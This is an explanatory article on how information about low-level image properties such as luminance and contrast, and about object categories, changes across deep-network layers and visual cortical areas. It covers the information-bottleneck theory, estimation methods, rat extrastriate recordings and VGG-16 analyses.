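# Losing image detail and gaining category information in deep networks and visual cortex, and the information-bottleneck account of learning

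## What it means for a layer or a brain area to carry information about an image

Deep neural networks that classify images and brain areas that recognise objects both process an image in stages. In the early stages, activity follows simple properties of the image, such as brightness, contrast and the orientation of edges. In the late stages, the category of the object is much easier to identify from the activity. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning have asked whether networks and brains discard image detail as they come to represent categories, and whether learning causes the loss. According to one answer from machine learning, the information-bottleneck account, a network first learns to fit its labels and later in training discards the input detail it does not need for them.

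It is unsettled whether higher visual areas in the brain drop simple features that lower areas already represent, because a second copy would be wasteful, or preserve them for later use. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026) describe both views in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*. They showed two macaques striped patterns with one of two tilts and tried to identify the tilt from brain scans. They were right about 66% of the time using V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and about 60% of the time using the far end of the pathway, compared with 50% for guessing. Some information about orientation survives, but it is hard to say how much from decoding accuracy alone. Measuring the amount requires a definition of information that applies to both brains and networks.

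### Deep networks and the ventral stream

A deep neural network is a chain of layers, each with many units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve called the activation function. Two common choices are tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the convolutional networks used for images, a unit receives input only from a small patch of the layer before, and units at different positions share the same weights. The last layer gives a probability for each category.

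A network starts with random weights. During training, it processes labelled images, and a loss function, usually cross-entropy, gives a penalty that grows as the probability the network assigns to the correct label shrinks. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images, which makes the descent noisy, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent. This procedure doesn't specify which properties of the image the intermediate layers should keep or drop.

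In primates, the comparable chain is the ventral stream, a series of cortical areas running from V1 at the back of the brain through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Damage to IT can leave an animal able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) argue in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* that the hard part of recognition is invariance. The same car casts a different pattern on the retina whenever its position, size, angle or lighting changes, and the brain has to treat all those patterns alike without confusing them with those from other objects.

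DiCarlo and colleagues describe the solution geometrically. The response to any image is a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, and the responses to all the views of one car form a curved surface. In the retina and V1, the surfaces for different objects are so tangled together that no flat plane can separate them. In IT, the surfaces are flatter and further apart, and a plane can separate them. A single downstream neuron could compute this separation by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a threshold. DiCarlo and colleagues add that the ventral stream puts information about the object into a form that a weighted sum can extract, and that it cannot create new information about the object along the way.

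### Entropy, mutual information and the limit on later stages

The impossibility follows from information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before one observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the values x that X can take. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explains entropy as roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no questions, on average, that one needs to find out the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely images have an entropy of 3 bits, since three questions that each halve the field will single out any one of them. A variable with only one possible value has an entropy of 0.

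Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable lowers the entropy of another:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [ p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t)) ]

Here H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains once T is known. Mutual information is the same in both directions, is never negative, and equals zero only when the two variables are independent. It cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. Unlike a correlation, it captures relationships of any kind, including nonlinear ones.

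To apply this to a network, let X be an image drawn at random from some collection, Y its category label, and T the pattern of activity that the image produces in a layer. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) treat the whole layer as one random variable and describe it by two numbers: I(X;T), the information the layer carries about the input, and I(T;Y), the information it carries about the category. A plot of one against the other is called an information plane. We can also compute the information T carries about a single low-level property, such as luminance. All of these values depend on the collection of images as well as on the network. A layer that perfectly separates eight images carries 3 bits about them, but might carry 15 bits about a larger collection.

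Two properties of mutual information matter here. The first is that transformations that can be undone exactly leave it unchanged, so I(X;T) = I(ψ(X);φ(T)) for any invertible functions ψ and φ. For example, if the pixels of every photograph are shuffled in the same way, the scrambled pictures carry exactly as much information about their categories as the originals, although no person could recognise anything in them. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge that this invariance has a serious drawback, because for a finite set of inputs, mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule for assigning categories from an essentially random one.

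The other property is the data processing inequality. When a variable C depends on A only through B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B): processing B cannot add information about A. In a network, the label goes with the image, the image determines the first layer, the first layer determines the second, and so on. The inequality then gives two descending series:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

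A whole layer can therefore never hold more information about the image, or about its category, than the layer before it. The two layers hold equal amounts when the step between them loses no relevant information, as with an invertible map.

The data processing inequality assumes that each stage depends on the image only through the stage before. Many networks have shortcut connections that skip layers, and brain areas receive input from several other areas. A layer or area with several inputs can carry more information about the image than any one of them, but no more than all of them combined. Brain recordings also sample only a small part of an area, and a sample from a later area can carry more information than a sample from an earlier one.

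Researchers nevertheless report that category information rises from layer to layer and from area to area. These rises must be in something other than the total, such as the information in single units. Suppose a layer has two units, each on or off at random, and an image belongs to category A when the units agree and to category B when they differ. Either unit alone gives no information about the category, because A and B remain equally likely whatever its state, but the two together give the full 1 bit. If a single unit in the next layer switches on exactly when those two differ, it carries 1 bit by itself. The category information in a single unit has then risen from 0 to 1 bit, while the total in the layer has stayed at 1 bit.

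Falls in information with depth need equally careful interpretation, because the inequality holds for any weights, including random ones. A ReLU erases the differences between negative values, and a layer with few units may be unable to keep apart all the patterns that reach it. Both effects are present before training begins. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, found that luminance information per unit declined with depth even in a network with random weights. A fall with depth is therefore expected in almost any chain of processing and is not by itself evidence about learning.

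### How researchers put numbers on information

The formula for mutual information requires the probability of every combination of values, but a unit's activity is continuous and can take infinitely many values. The simplest remedy is binning. The researcher divides the range of activity into a finite number of intervals, counts how often each interval occurs with each image (or label, or brightness level), and puts the resulting frequencies into the formula. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the activity of each unit into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1. Their largest hidden layer had only 12 units, but even that allows about 5 × 10¹⁷ joint patterns. They could still do the count because the network had only 4,096 possible inputs, and they ran all of them.

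The estimate of I(X;T) depends strongly on the width of the intervals, or bins. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally likely classes. If the bins are so narrow that nearly every point has its own, the estimate is near log₂ 512, or 9 bits. If they are so wide that all the points share one, it is 0. If the points of each class form a tight cluster and each cluster has its own bin, it is 2 bits, the information needed to identify the class. Widening the bins has the same effect as shrinking the activity, so the estimate can drop during training merely because the points have moved closer together, even if every image still produces a distinct pattern.

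A binned estimate of mutual information describes a layer at one chosen resolution, so it can violate the data processing inequality, although true mutual information cannot. A layer that multiplies all activity by ten adds no information, but it spreads the points over more bins and raises the estimate. Binning also always gives a finite estimate, even when the true value of I(X;T) is infinite, as it can be in a noiseless network with continuous activity.

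Binning is more reliable when the researcher looks at one unit and one image property at a time. Muratore and colleagues divided a unit's activity into 20 bins and the property, such as luminance, into another 20, giving 400 combinations that 1,500 test images can cover reasonably well. They applied a standard correction for small samples, because chance coincidences in limited data make unrelated variables look related. They then divided the estimated information by the entropy of the property, which puts all properties on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged over the units they had sampled from the layer. This measure misses information that units carry only in combination, so a fall in the average could mean either that the layer has lost the information or that it has spread it across many units.

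A decoder uses the activity of many units at once. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to the activity of each layer without changing the network. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activity for each category and turns the sums into probabilities. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, the probes' error on held-out images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last.

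Part of that improvement may come from the method. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a layer (the output of one filter across the whole image) into a single number. Probes of later layers therefore had more numbers to work with, since the input has only three colour channels and the last blocks have 2,048. But the error also fell across blocks with equal numbers of channels, from 0.77 to 0.51 over six blocks of 1,024 and from 0.41 to 0.31 over the last three, so the categories did become easier to read out. Since the information about them cannot have grown, Alain and Bengio conclude that networks distil representations that are convenient for computation, and that information content in Shannon's sense is the wrong way to describe this achievement. Their example is a lion shown either as a picture or as a page of raw file code. The code contains more information,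 but only the picture would let a person recognise the lion in time to react.

Accuracy is only a rough measure of information in bits. When two options are equally likely and errors are equally common in both directions, 60% accuracy corresponds to about 0.03 bits and 66% to about 0.08. The accuracies that Karami and colleagues obtained from their macaques therefore correspond to a small fraction of the 1 bit needed to distinguish the two tilts. Scanner noise accounts for an unknown share of the shortfall.

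Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave measurements of this kind a general theory. They begin by fixing a family of predictors, V, which might contain all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Usable information is the improvement that access to X brings:

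I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The symbol ∅ stands for a prediction made without seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error distribution, usable information equals the total variance multiplied by R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

When the family is restricted, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and usable information can rise from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the coded text carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation would break the code. A reader with limited computing power can get almost no information from the coded text, so decrypting it creates usable information. In the example of the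 two units that agree or differ, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities can do no better on the first layer than assign both categories equal probability. It extracts 0 bits from that layer and the full bit from the next.

Usable information also has a direction, since Y can be easy to predict from X even when X is practically impossible to predict from Y. It is easier to estimate than mutual information, because Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error from using a finite sample, provided the family V is not too rich. But every value is relative to the family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this to linear predictors: a representation that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information and low usable information. If a linear decoder fails to find brightness in a late layer, the layer may still carry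 information about it.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, fit a decoder that reconstructs a layer's input from its output, and report the share of variance it recovers on held-out images. They treat this share as a form of usable information. They interpret it as a lower bound because larger decoders kept recovering more when a layer compressed its input into fewer dimensions.

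### The information bottleneck

The measures above describe what a representation keeps, whereas the information bottleneck is a theory of what it should keep. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from data compression. A transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps the words but loses the speaker's voice, so whether it is a good summary depends on what one wants to know. Earlier theory required the user to make that choice by supplying a formula for how bad each kind of distortion is. Tishby and colleagues replaced the formula with a second variable, Y, and called information about the original signal, X, relevant to the extent that it is information about Y. For speech, Y might be the transcript or the speaker's identity.

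The best representation T is then the one that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The first term penalizes information kept about the input. The second rewards information kept about the relevant variable, and β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the relevant variable can offset. At β = 0 there is no reward, so it is best to give every input the same representation. As β grows, more detailed representations become worthwhile.

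The idea comes from statistics, where a sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some quantity of interest. The number of heads in a hundred tosses is sufficient for judging whether a coin is biased, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. A minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest such summary and can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. Tishby and colleagues mention the connection briefly, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby explain that among all summaries S with I(S;Y) = I(X;Y), the minimal one has the smallest I(S;X). Because exact solutions exist only for special families of probability distributions, the bottleneck relaxes the problem by allowing the mapping from input to representation to be partly random, and by allowing the representation to capture only some of the relevant information when capturing all of it would require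 keeping too much information about the input.

Suppose there are eight equally likely images, one for each combination of two categories and four brightness levels. Category and brightness are independent, so the images' 3 bits of entropy consist of 1 bit for category and 2 bits for brightness. Let Y be the category. The table shows how many bits each of four representations carries about the image and about Y. It also gives the value of the objective, where lower is better, at two settings of β.

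| What T keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective | At β = 0.5 | At β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Category alone | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 0.5 | −1 |
| Everything | 3 | 1 | 3 − β | 2.5 | 1 |

Keeping nothing scores best when β is below 1, because the reward for keeping a bit about category is then smaller than the penalty. When β is above 1, keeping only the category scores best. Keeping everything scores 2 bits worse than keeping only the category, however large β is, because the 2 bits about brightness add to the penalty but not to the reward.

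No representation can have a lower objective than the best ones in the table. By the data processing inequality, I(T;Y) is at most I(X;T), so the objective is at least (1 − β) I(T;Y). Since I(T;Y) lies between 0 and 1, the lowest value this allows is 0 when β is below 1 and 1 − β when β is above 1. The best representations in the table reach both limits.

The general solution that Tishby and colleagues derived explains why brightness drops out. In it, the probability that an input x receives the representation t is

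p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. An input tends to receive a representation whose typical labels resemble its own. The four brightness versions of a category all have the same label, so the formula treats them identically.

At exactly β = 1, keeping nothing and keeping only the category both score 0. So does any mixture of the two, such as a representation that gives the category half the time and a blank otherwise, which keeps half a bit about the image and half a bit about the category. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that the same behaviour occurs whenever each input has exactly one correct label, as in most classification data sets. (They attach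 β to I(X;T) instead, so their β is the inverse of the one above.) A plain copy of the label is optimal for every β above 1, so changing β does not produce the gradual trade-off between compression and prediction that gives the theory much of its appeal. They also show that the layers of a network with very low error can differ in how much they compress, but hardly in how much they predict. In the eight-image example, if the output always names the category correctly, every earlier layer must hold the full 1 bit about the category, because later layers cannot recover lost information.

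Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, not the bottleneck objective. Cross-entropy falls as the network predicts the label better, but it does not penalise information about the input, so a network that keeps everything and a network that keeps only the category can both reach the lowest possible loss. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby propose that stochastic gradient descent still moves the layers towards the bottleneck optimum. This is a claim about what happens during training, and no inequality guarantees it.

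### A fall over depth and a fall over training

Researchers can look for a fall in information by comparing different layers at one point in training, or the same layer at different points in training. Writers often use "compression" for both kinds of fall. It is clearer to reserve that word for a fall in I(X;T) during training, and to use "pruning" for a fall in low-level image information from earlier to later layers or areas.

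In the eight-image example, a fall in information with depth and compression during training can each occur without the other. Suppose that before training, a network's first layer carries all 3 bits and its second carries 1 bit, which separates the two darker levels from the two brighter ones. After training, the first layer still carries 3 bits and the second still carries 1, but that bit now separates the categories. I(X;T) falls with depth both before and after training, but training has not changed it in either layer, so there has been no compression. Training has still changed what the second layer represents, since its brightness information has gone from 1 bit to 0 and its category information from 0 to 1. Now suppose that both layers of a different network carry 3 bits before training and 1 bit afterward. Both layers have compressed, but I(X;T) does not fall from the first layer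 to the second either before or after training.

A common control is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Any loss that also appears there comes from the architecture. Muratore and colleagues also build hybrid networks, with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it, to test whether the later layers lose information because of what they learned or only because they come later. Spiridonov and colleagues subtract the recoverability of a random layer from that of the trained layer and attribute the difference to learning.

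These controls compare the end of training with its beginning, so they miss changes in between. A layer might start with 1 bit of information about the input, rise to 3 while the network fits its labels, and then fall to 2. Compared with a random network, it would appear to have gained information, even though it compressed later in training. Only repeated measurements during training can reveal such a phase, and the results of these measurements conflict. Geiger's survey found that some studies observed compression, others did not, and several got different answers depending on the network or estimation method. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the findings as inconsistent and attributes this to the difficulty of estimating mutual information.

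Researchers cannot reset the weights in a brain, and they seldom have recordings from before an animal learned to see, but they can compare animals with different training. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* reports that objects were easier to separate linearly using activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex in macaques that had learned an object task than in macaques that had not. This is evidence that learning increases usable information about objects in IT, but it does not show whether IT in the trained animals held less information about the rest of the image.

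## Rat visual cortex loses luminance information and gains object information

In the rat, three small visual areas lie in a row beside V1: the lateromedial (LM), laterointermediate (LI) and laterolateral (LL) areas. A single probe inserted at an angle can record from several of them at once. In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017) used such probes to test whether these areas work like the primate ventral stream. If they do, neurons further from V1 should carry less information about an image's low-level properties and more about which object it shows, whatever the object's position, size or angle.

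The 2015 review *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* concludes that rats can recognise objects despite changes in view. It describes an experiment in which rats learned to tell two objects apart in their default views and were then shown many new views of them.

### The recordings

Tafazoli and colleagues recorded from 26 anaesthetised rats that had not been trained on the objects. They showed ten objects, six modelled on real things and four artificial shapes, for a quarter of a second at a time. The main analysis used 23 views of each object, or 230 images. Eight views differed in horizontal position. The other 15 differed in size, rotation or luminance, and appeared near the neuron's receptive field, the region of the visual field in which a stimulus affects its firing. Each image appeared about 26 times.

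The recordings yielded 771 units that responded to the images and carried a statistically significant amount of information about them. Some were single neurons, and others were clusters of neurons whose spikes the researchers could not separate. For each presentation, they counted a unit's spikes in a 150-millisecond window that began with its response, and sorted the counts into three equally full bins. A response with three possible values can carry at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. Using only three bins left about nine trials per image and bin, enough to correct reliably for small samples.

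To measure luminance, the researchers mapped each unit's receptive field with moving bars, weighted every image by that map and added up the result. The total is the amount of light an image puts on the receptive field, which depends on the object's brightness and how much of the receptive field the object covers.

### Splitting off luminance

Tafazoli and colleagues then divided the information in each unit's response into two parts:

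I(R;S) = I(R;L) + I(R;S′|L)

Here R is the spike count, S is the image shown, out of 230, L is its luminance, and S′ is everything else that distinguishes the images. They sorted the images by luminance into 23 bins of ten. Identifying an image then means finding its luminance bin and picking it out from the ten images there. The first term on the right measures how much information the spike count gives about the bin, and the second measures how much it gives about the image once the bin is known.

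One example V1 neuron fired more as luminance rose and responded about equally to the ten images in any one luminance bin. An example LL neuron showed no steady change with luminance but responded very differently to images within the same bin.

Median total information fell from about 0.12 bits per neuron in V1 to about 0.06 in LL, and nearly all of the loss was in luminance information. Luminance-independent information made up about half of the total in LL, roughly twice its share in each of the other three areas. These medians suggest that a typical neuron carried about 0.03 bits of luminance-independent information in both V1 and LL, while its luminance information fell from about 0.09 bits to 0.03. Pruning was incomplete, since about half of the information in a typical LL neuron was still about luminance.

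The first term includes information about anything that varies with luminance. When an object moves out of a receptive field, the light on the field changes, so some of V1's "luminance information" is also information about position and size. Tafazoli and colleagues checked the effect of luminance more directly by showing each object at 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its full luminance. Firing rose steeply with luminance in V1 and LM and less steeply in LI and LL, where some neurons responded most to intermediate levels.

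They repeated the decomposition using contrast, defined as the standard deviation of the weighted luminance values inside the receptive field, instead of luminance. They used only images that covered at least a tenth of the receptive field, and only units with at least 23 such images. Contrast information fell at each step from V1 to LL, and contrast-independent information was highest in LL. This result is not wholly independent of the first, because an object that moves across the edge of a receptive field changes both its contrast and its luminance.

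### Splitting off object identity

A second decomposition divides the same total differently:

I(R;S) = I(R;O) + I(R;T|O)

O is the identity of the object and T is its transformation (the particular view). The representation here is the response R, not T. To compute I(R;O), Tafazoli and colleagues pooled the responses to all 23 views of an object and measured how well the pooled responses distinguished one object from another. The other term is information about the view once the object is known.

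The same bit of information can have different labels in the two decompositions. Suppose there are four equally likely images, two of a cube and two of a ball, and a neuron that either fires or stays silent. The table gives the information in bits for three cases.

| The neuron fires for | Images shown | Luminance | Rest, given luminance | Object | View, given object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright images | Each object once bright, once dim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
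| The cube | Each object once bright, once dim | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bright images | Cube always bright, ball always dim | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last case, the neuron responds only to brightness, yet it carries a full bit of information about the object. A neuron that responded only to the cube's shape would produce the same four numbers.

The rat experiment had this luminance confound because some of the ten objects were brighter than others across most of their views. Tafazoli and colleagues computed the object information for every pair of objects. When they included all pairs, neurons in LM and LI carried the most, followed by V1 neurons and then LL neurons. They also calculated that luminance alone, without any neural data, gave a great deal of information about which object was present.

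They regard this object information as an artefact of showing so few views. In natural vision, an object casts thousands of different images on the retina, and its brightness would not identify it. They therefore kept only pairs in which the dimmer object had at least 90% of the mean luminance of the brighter one. Within those pairs, luminance carried no information about the object, and the ranking of the areas changed. LL neurons now carried about twice as much object information as neurons in V1 or LM, and about 50% more than neurons in LI.

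Matching the objects' brightness is reasonable for testing whether these areas represent shape in a way that tolerates changes of view, but it limits the result. Object information per neuron rises from V1 to LL when objects are about equally bright, but across all the pairs in this experiment, V1 neurons carried more object information than LL neurons.

### What a linear decoder can read out

Object information may be present in a form that is hard to use, so Tafazoli and colleagues also measured linear separability. For a single neuron, they chose a threshold spike count and guessed one object above it and the other below. They scored the guesses by the mutual information between the guessed and the actual object. The score was about four times as large in LL as in V1 or LM, with LI in between. It rose more steeply than object information, which doubled, because a threshold could extract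 about 70% of the object information in LL neurons and only about 55% in V1 neurons.

These differences are a few thousandths of a bit per neuron. To see whether they mattered for larger groups, the researchers trained linear classifiers on up to 96 units from each area, combining units from different sessions as if they had been recorded together. The table gives the accuracy for 96 units (chance is 50%) and the size of each area.

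| Area | Units recorded | Surface relative to V1 | Accuracy with 96 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 228 | 100% | about 66% |
| LM | 131 | 31% | about 59% |
| LI | 260 | 3.5% | about 68% |
| LL | 152 | 2.1% | about 76% |

When the researchers mixed views of both objects in each group and tested whether classifiers could separate the groups, accuracy was barely above chance in every area, so LL's advantage is specific to objects. In all but one of the comparisons, 48 LL units did better than 96 units from any other area, so the advantage does not come only from each LL neuron carrying more information. In a harder test, the researchers trained a classifier on a single view of each object and tested it on the others. Accuracy approached 60% in LL and barely exceeded 50% elsewhere.

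The population results come from only three pairs of objects, the only ones whose luminance matched to within 20% for enough neurons in every area. With a looser limit of 40%, 23 pairs qualified. LL still did best, but V1 did as well as LI, as expected if V1 neurons were responding to the remaining differences in brightness. LM never did better than V1, and Tafazoli and colleagues do not clearly assign it to the object pathway. Muratore and colleagues later used these recordings to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the activity, roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies, for comparison with an image classifier.

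### Information per neuron and information per area

The rise in object information per neuron does not conflict with the data processing inequality. Tafazoli and colleagues point out that LL has about a fiftieth of V1's surface and far fewer neurons, so each neuron can carry more information while the area as a whole carries less. LL also receives some input that bypasses the areas in between, either directly from V1 or from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex.

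Tafazoli and colleagues also measured the fall in luminance information neuron by neuron, so LL as a whole might still represent luminance precisely. They decoded object identity from groups of neurons but did not try to decode luminance that way.

The researchers ruled out simpler explanations for the single-neuron results. Receptive fields in LL are about twice as wide as in V1, but the luminance-independent share still rose when they compared neurons with similar field sizes. Firing rates also fell from V1 to LL, which could by itself reduce the information in a response. When they kept only the best-isolated neurons, the rates no longer differed significantly between areas, but both main trends remained.

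### Anaesthesia, stimuli and species

Anaesthesia can depress cortical activity, especially in higher areas. Tafazoli and colleagues used it anyway because they needed to show hundreds of images many times each and wanted to study the first sweep of activity through the areas without effects of attention or task. They cite studies in which visual neurons had similar tuning in awake and anaesthetised mice.

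Later work suggests that an animal's state can affect how activity differs between visual areas. Piasini, Soltuzu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies*, showed movies to anaesthetised rats and measured how long the pattern of activity in each area persisted. Patterns should last longer where neurons tolerate an object's movements, and they lasted longer in LM, LI and LL than in V1. In existing recordings from awake animals, the trend was sharper in running mice, weaker in stationary mice and absent in rats whose bodies were restrained. Persistence is a different measure from luminance or object information, but because the trend was absent in awake rats, all results from anaesthetised rats call for caution.

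The choice of objects is another source of doubt. Matteucci, Bellacosa Marotti and colleagues (2019), from the same laboratory, acknowledge in *Nonlinear processing of shape information in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* that such experiments depend on idiosyncratic choices of stimuli and that earlier studies found much weaker specialisation for objects in these areas. In one of those studies, no lateral area supported shape recognition across a change of position better than V1 did. Tafazoli and colleagues reply that the study tested only one change of position and did not take luminance into account. Matteucci and colleagues compared V1 and LL using drifting stripes and visual noise instead of objects. V1 responses rose and fell with the passing stripes far more than LL responses did, which fits with greater tolerance to position in LL.

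*Neural discriminability in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (2015) provides independent support. It compared neural responses to shapes with the behaviour of other rats that had to tell the shapes apart. V1 activity reflected how similar the shapes' pixels were. Activity in higher areas matched the rats' behaviour more closely, with the closest match in TO, an area beyond LL.

*Object manifold geometry across the mouse cortical visual hierarchy*, a much larger study published with reviews in eLife in 2026, also found that lateral areas represented objects well. Object identity was easiest to decode linearly in LM, LI and a neighbouring area, AL. The high rank of LM differs from the result in rats. One reviewer suggested that the explanation could be low-level, because neurons in these three areas tend to have receptive fields in the upper visual field, where the objects may have appeared.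 The reviewer also noted that a simple filter model reached about 58% accuracy on the mice's task, not far below the mice's roughly 65%.

In *Do rats see like we see?*, a commentary on the original rat study, Rust (2017) calls the similarity between rats and primates compelling because their visual systems differ so much. Rats lack a fovea, the part of the primate retina used for fine detail, and devote much less of their cortex to vision. She concludes that the two may recognise objects in broadly similar ways, but leaves open whether the mechanisms are the same. Rust has a connection to the rat study, since she and Davide Zoccolan, who leads the rat laboratory, both co-authored the 2012 review by DiCarlo and colleagues that set out the theory.

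Some later work stresses the differences between rodents and primates. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* (2023) found no signals in mouse areas V1, LM or RL that separated a figure from its background regardless of texture. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) describes the mouse as poorly suited to studying hierarchical object recognition because of its low visual acuity and small visual cortex. Both papers concern mice, so they limit inferences from rodents to primates more than they challenge the measurements in rats.

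### What the experiment can say about learning

The rats had not learned to recognise the objects and were shown them under anaesthesia. Tafazoli and colleagues conclude that the tolerance they found did not come from supervised learning, and describe the higher areas as banks of general-purpose feature detectors. However, the rats were 3 to 12 months old, so months of ordinary visual experience could have shaped those detectors without labels.

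The recordings compare areas only in adult rats, so they can show pruning but not compression. There is also no rat equivalent of the control network with random weights, so the connections between the rat's visual areas might produce some of the decline in luminance information without learning.

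## Layer by layer through the image classifier VGG-16

Artificial networks allow the control that the rat recordings lacked. Muratore and colleagues, who include members of the rat laboratory, compared a copy of VGG-16 trained to classify ImageNet photographs with a copy that had random weights. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, whose units each receive input from every unit in the previous layer.

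### Five measurements in each layer

Muratore and colleagues drew 250 units at random from each layer. They used 1,500 photographs from ImageNet's validation set to estimate how much information each unit carried about four image properties and the category label, on their normalised scale from 0 to 1.

A unit in the first layer receives input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, while units in the last layers receive input from the whole image. The researchers therefore computed the four image properties for each unit using only the part of the image inside its receptive field. The table shows how the average information per unit changed with depth.

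| Property | Definition | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance | Mean pixel intensity | Far below the random network from the first layer, then falls steadily | Falls gradually |
| Contrast | Mean strength of local changes in brightness | Peaks at the third convolutional layer, then falls sharply | Lower in the first layers, higher in the last |
| Orientation | Angle of the dominant edge | Peaks at the fifth convolutional layer, then falls sharply | No such peak |
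| Corners | Angles of the two dominant edges | Peaks at the fifth convolutional layer, then falls more gradually | No such peak |
| Category | ImageNet label | Low and flat for half the depth, then rises, most steeply in the fully connected layers | No trend |

Many patches contain no clear edge, so for orientation and corners the researchers kept only the 200 units and the 400 or 500 images with the clearest edges. They also left out the first two layers, whose patches are too small. The trends largely held when they measured activity after the ReLU instead of before it, and in other VGG networks.

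Luminance information is lost early because of how the filters weight pixels. If every pixel in a first-layer unit's patch brightens by the same amount, the unit's weighted sum changes by that amount times the sum of the weights. In a filter with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, the weights sum to zero. The filter therefore gives 0 for any uniform patch, whether black, grey or white, and responds only when brightness changes from left to right.

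Training tends to produce edge-detecting filters like this one. Random weights seldom cancel in such a small filter, so a random filter's output follows the brightness of the patch. Muratore and colleagues confirmed that the average weight of first-layer filters was much closer to zero in the trained network than in the random one. Filters in deeper layers have more weights, and the average of many random weights tends towards zero, which explains the gradual fall in the random network. A filter whose weights sum to zero can still carry some luminance information, because doubling the light on a patch also doubles the differences between its pixels.

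The later peaks come in order of complexity. Muratore and colleagues suggest that networks use contrast to detect edges, edges to detect corners, and corners to detect shapes. They also suggest that a simple property may become useless or even harmful once later layers have built on it. The order of the peaks fits this account, but the researchers did not test whether keeping the simple properties would harm the network.

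Category information is hard to compare with the other four properties in early layers because the label belongs to the whole photograph. A unit that receives input from only a few pixels can carry little information about it, even after training. The researchers therefore also trained linear classifiers to distinguish ten categories using 100 units at a time. In the first half of the network, accuracy was above chance but about the same for the trained and random copies. After that, accuracy in the trained copy rose along with the category information in single units and was close to perfect in the fully connected layers.

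### Trained layers followed by random layers

The fully random network differs from the trained one in every layer, so comparing the two does not show which layers remove information. The hybrid networks, trained up to a chosen layer and random after it, are more informative. If the last trained layer is the third, the fourth layer receives the same input as in the fully trained network and has the same receptive fields, activation function and number of units. If the architecture alone removed contrast information, that information should fall at the fourth layer in both networks.

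Contrast information fell only in the trained network. In the hybrids, it kept rising through the random convolutional layers and dropped only in the second fully connected layer. This pattern held whether the last trained layer was the third, fifth, seventh, ninth or eleventh. Contrast information probably rises because a random unit adds up the outputs of many edge detectors, and the total's size grows with the contrast of the patch. Training the later layers must have replaced these sums with combinations that depend less on contrast.

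Training caused only part of the losses. In the hybrid whose last trained layer was the fifth, orientation information still fell steeply from the sixth layer on. The researchers attribute this fall to architecture, such as the growth of receptive fields. But the hybrid's last layers held substantially more orientation information than those of the fully trained network, so training contributed to the loss there. The results for corners were similar but noisier. Luminance information was also higher in the hybrids than in the fully trained network.

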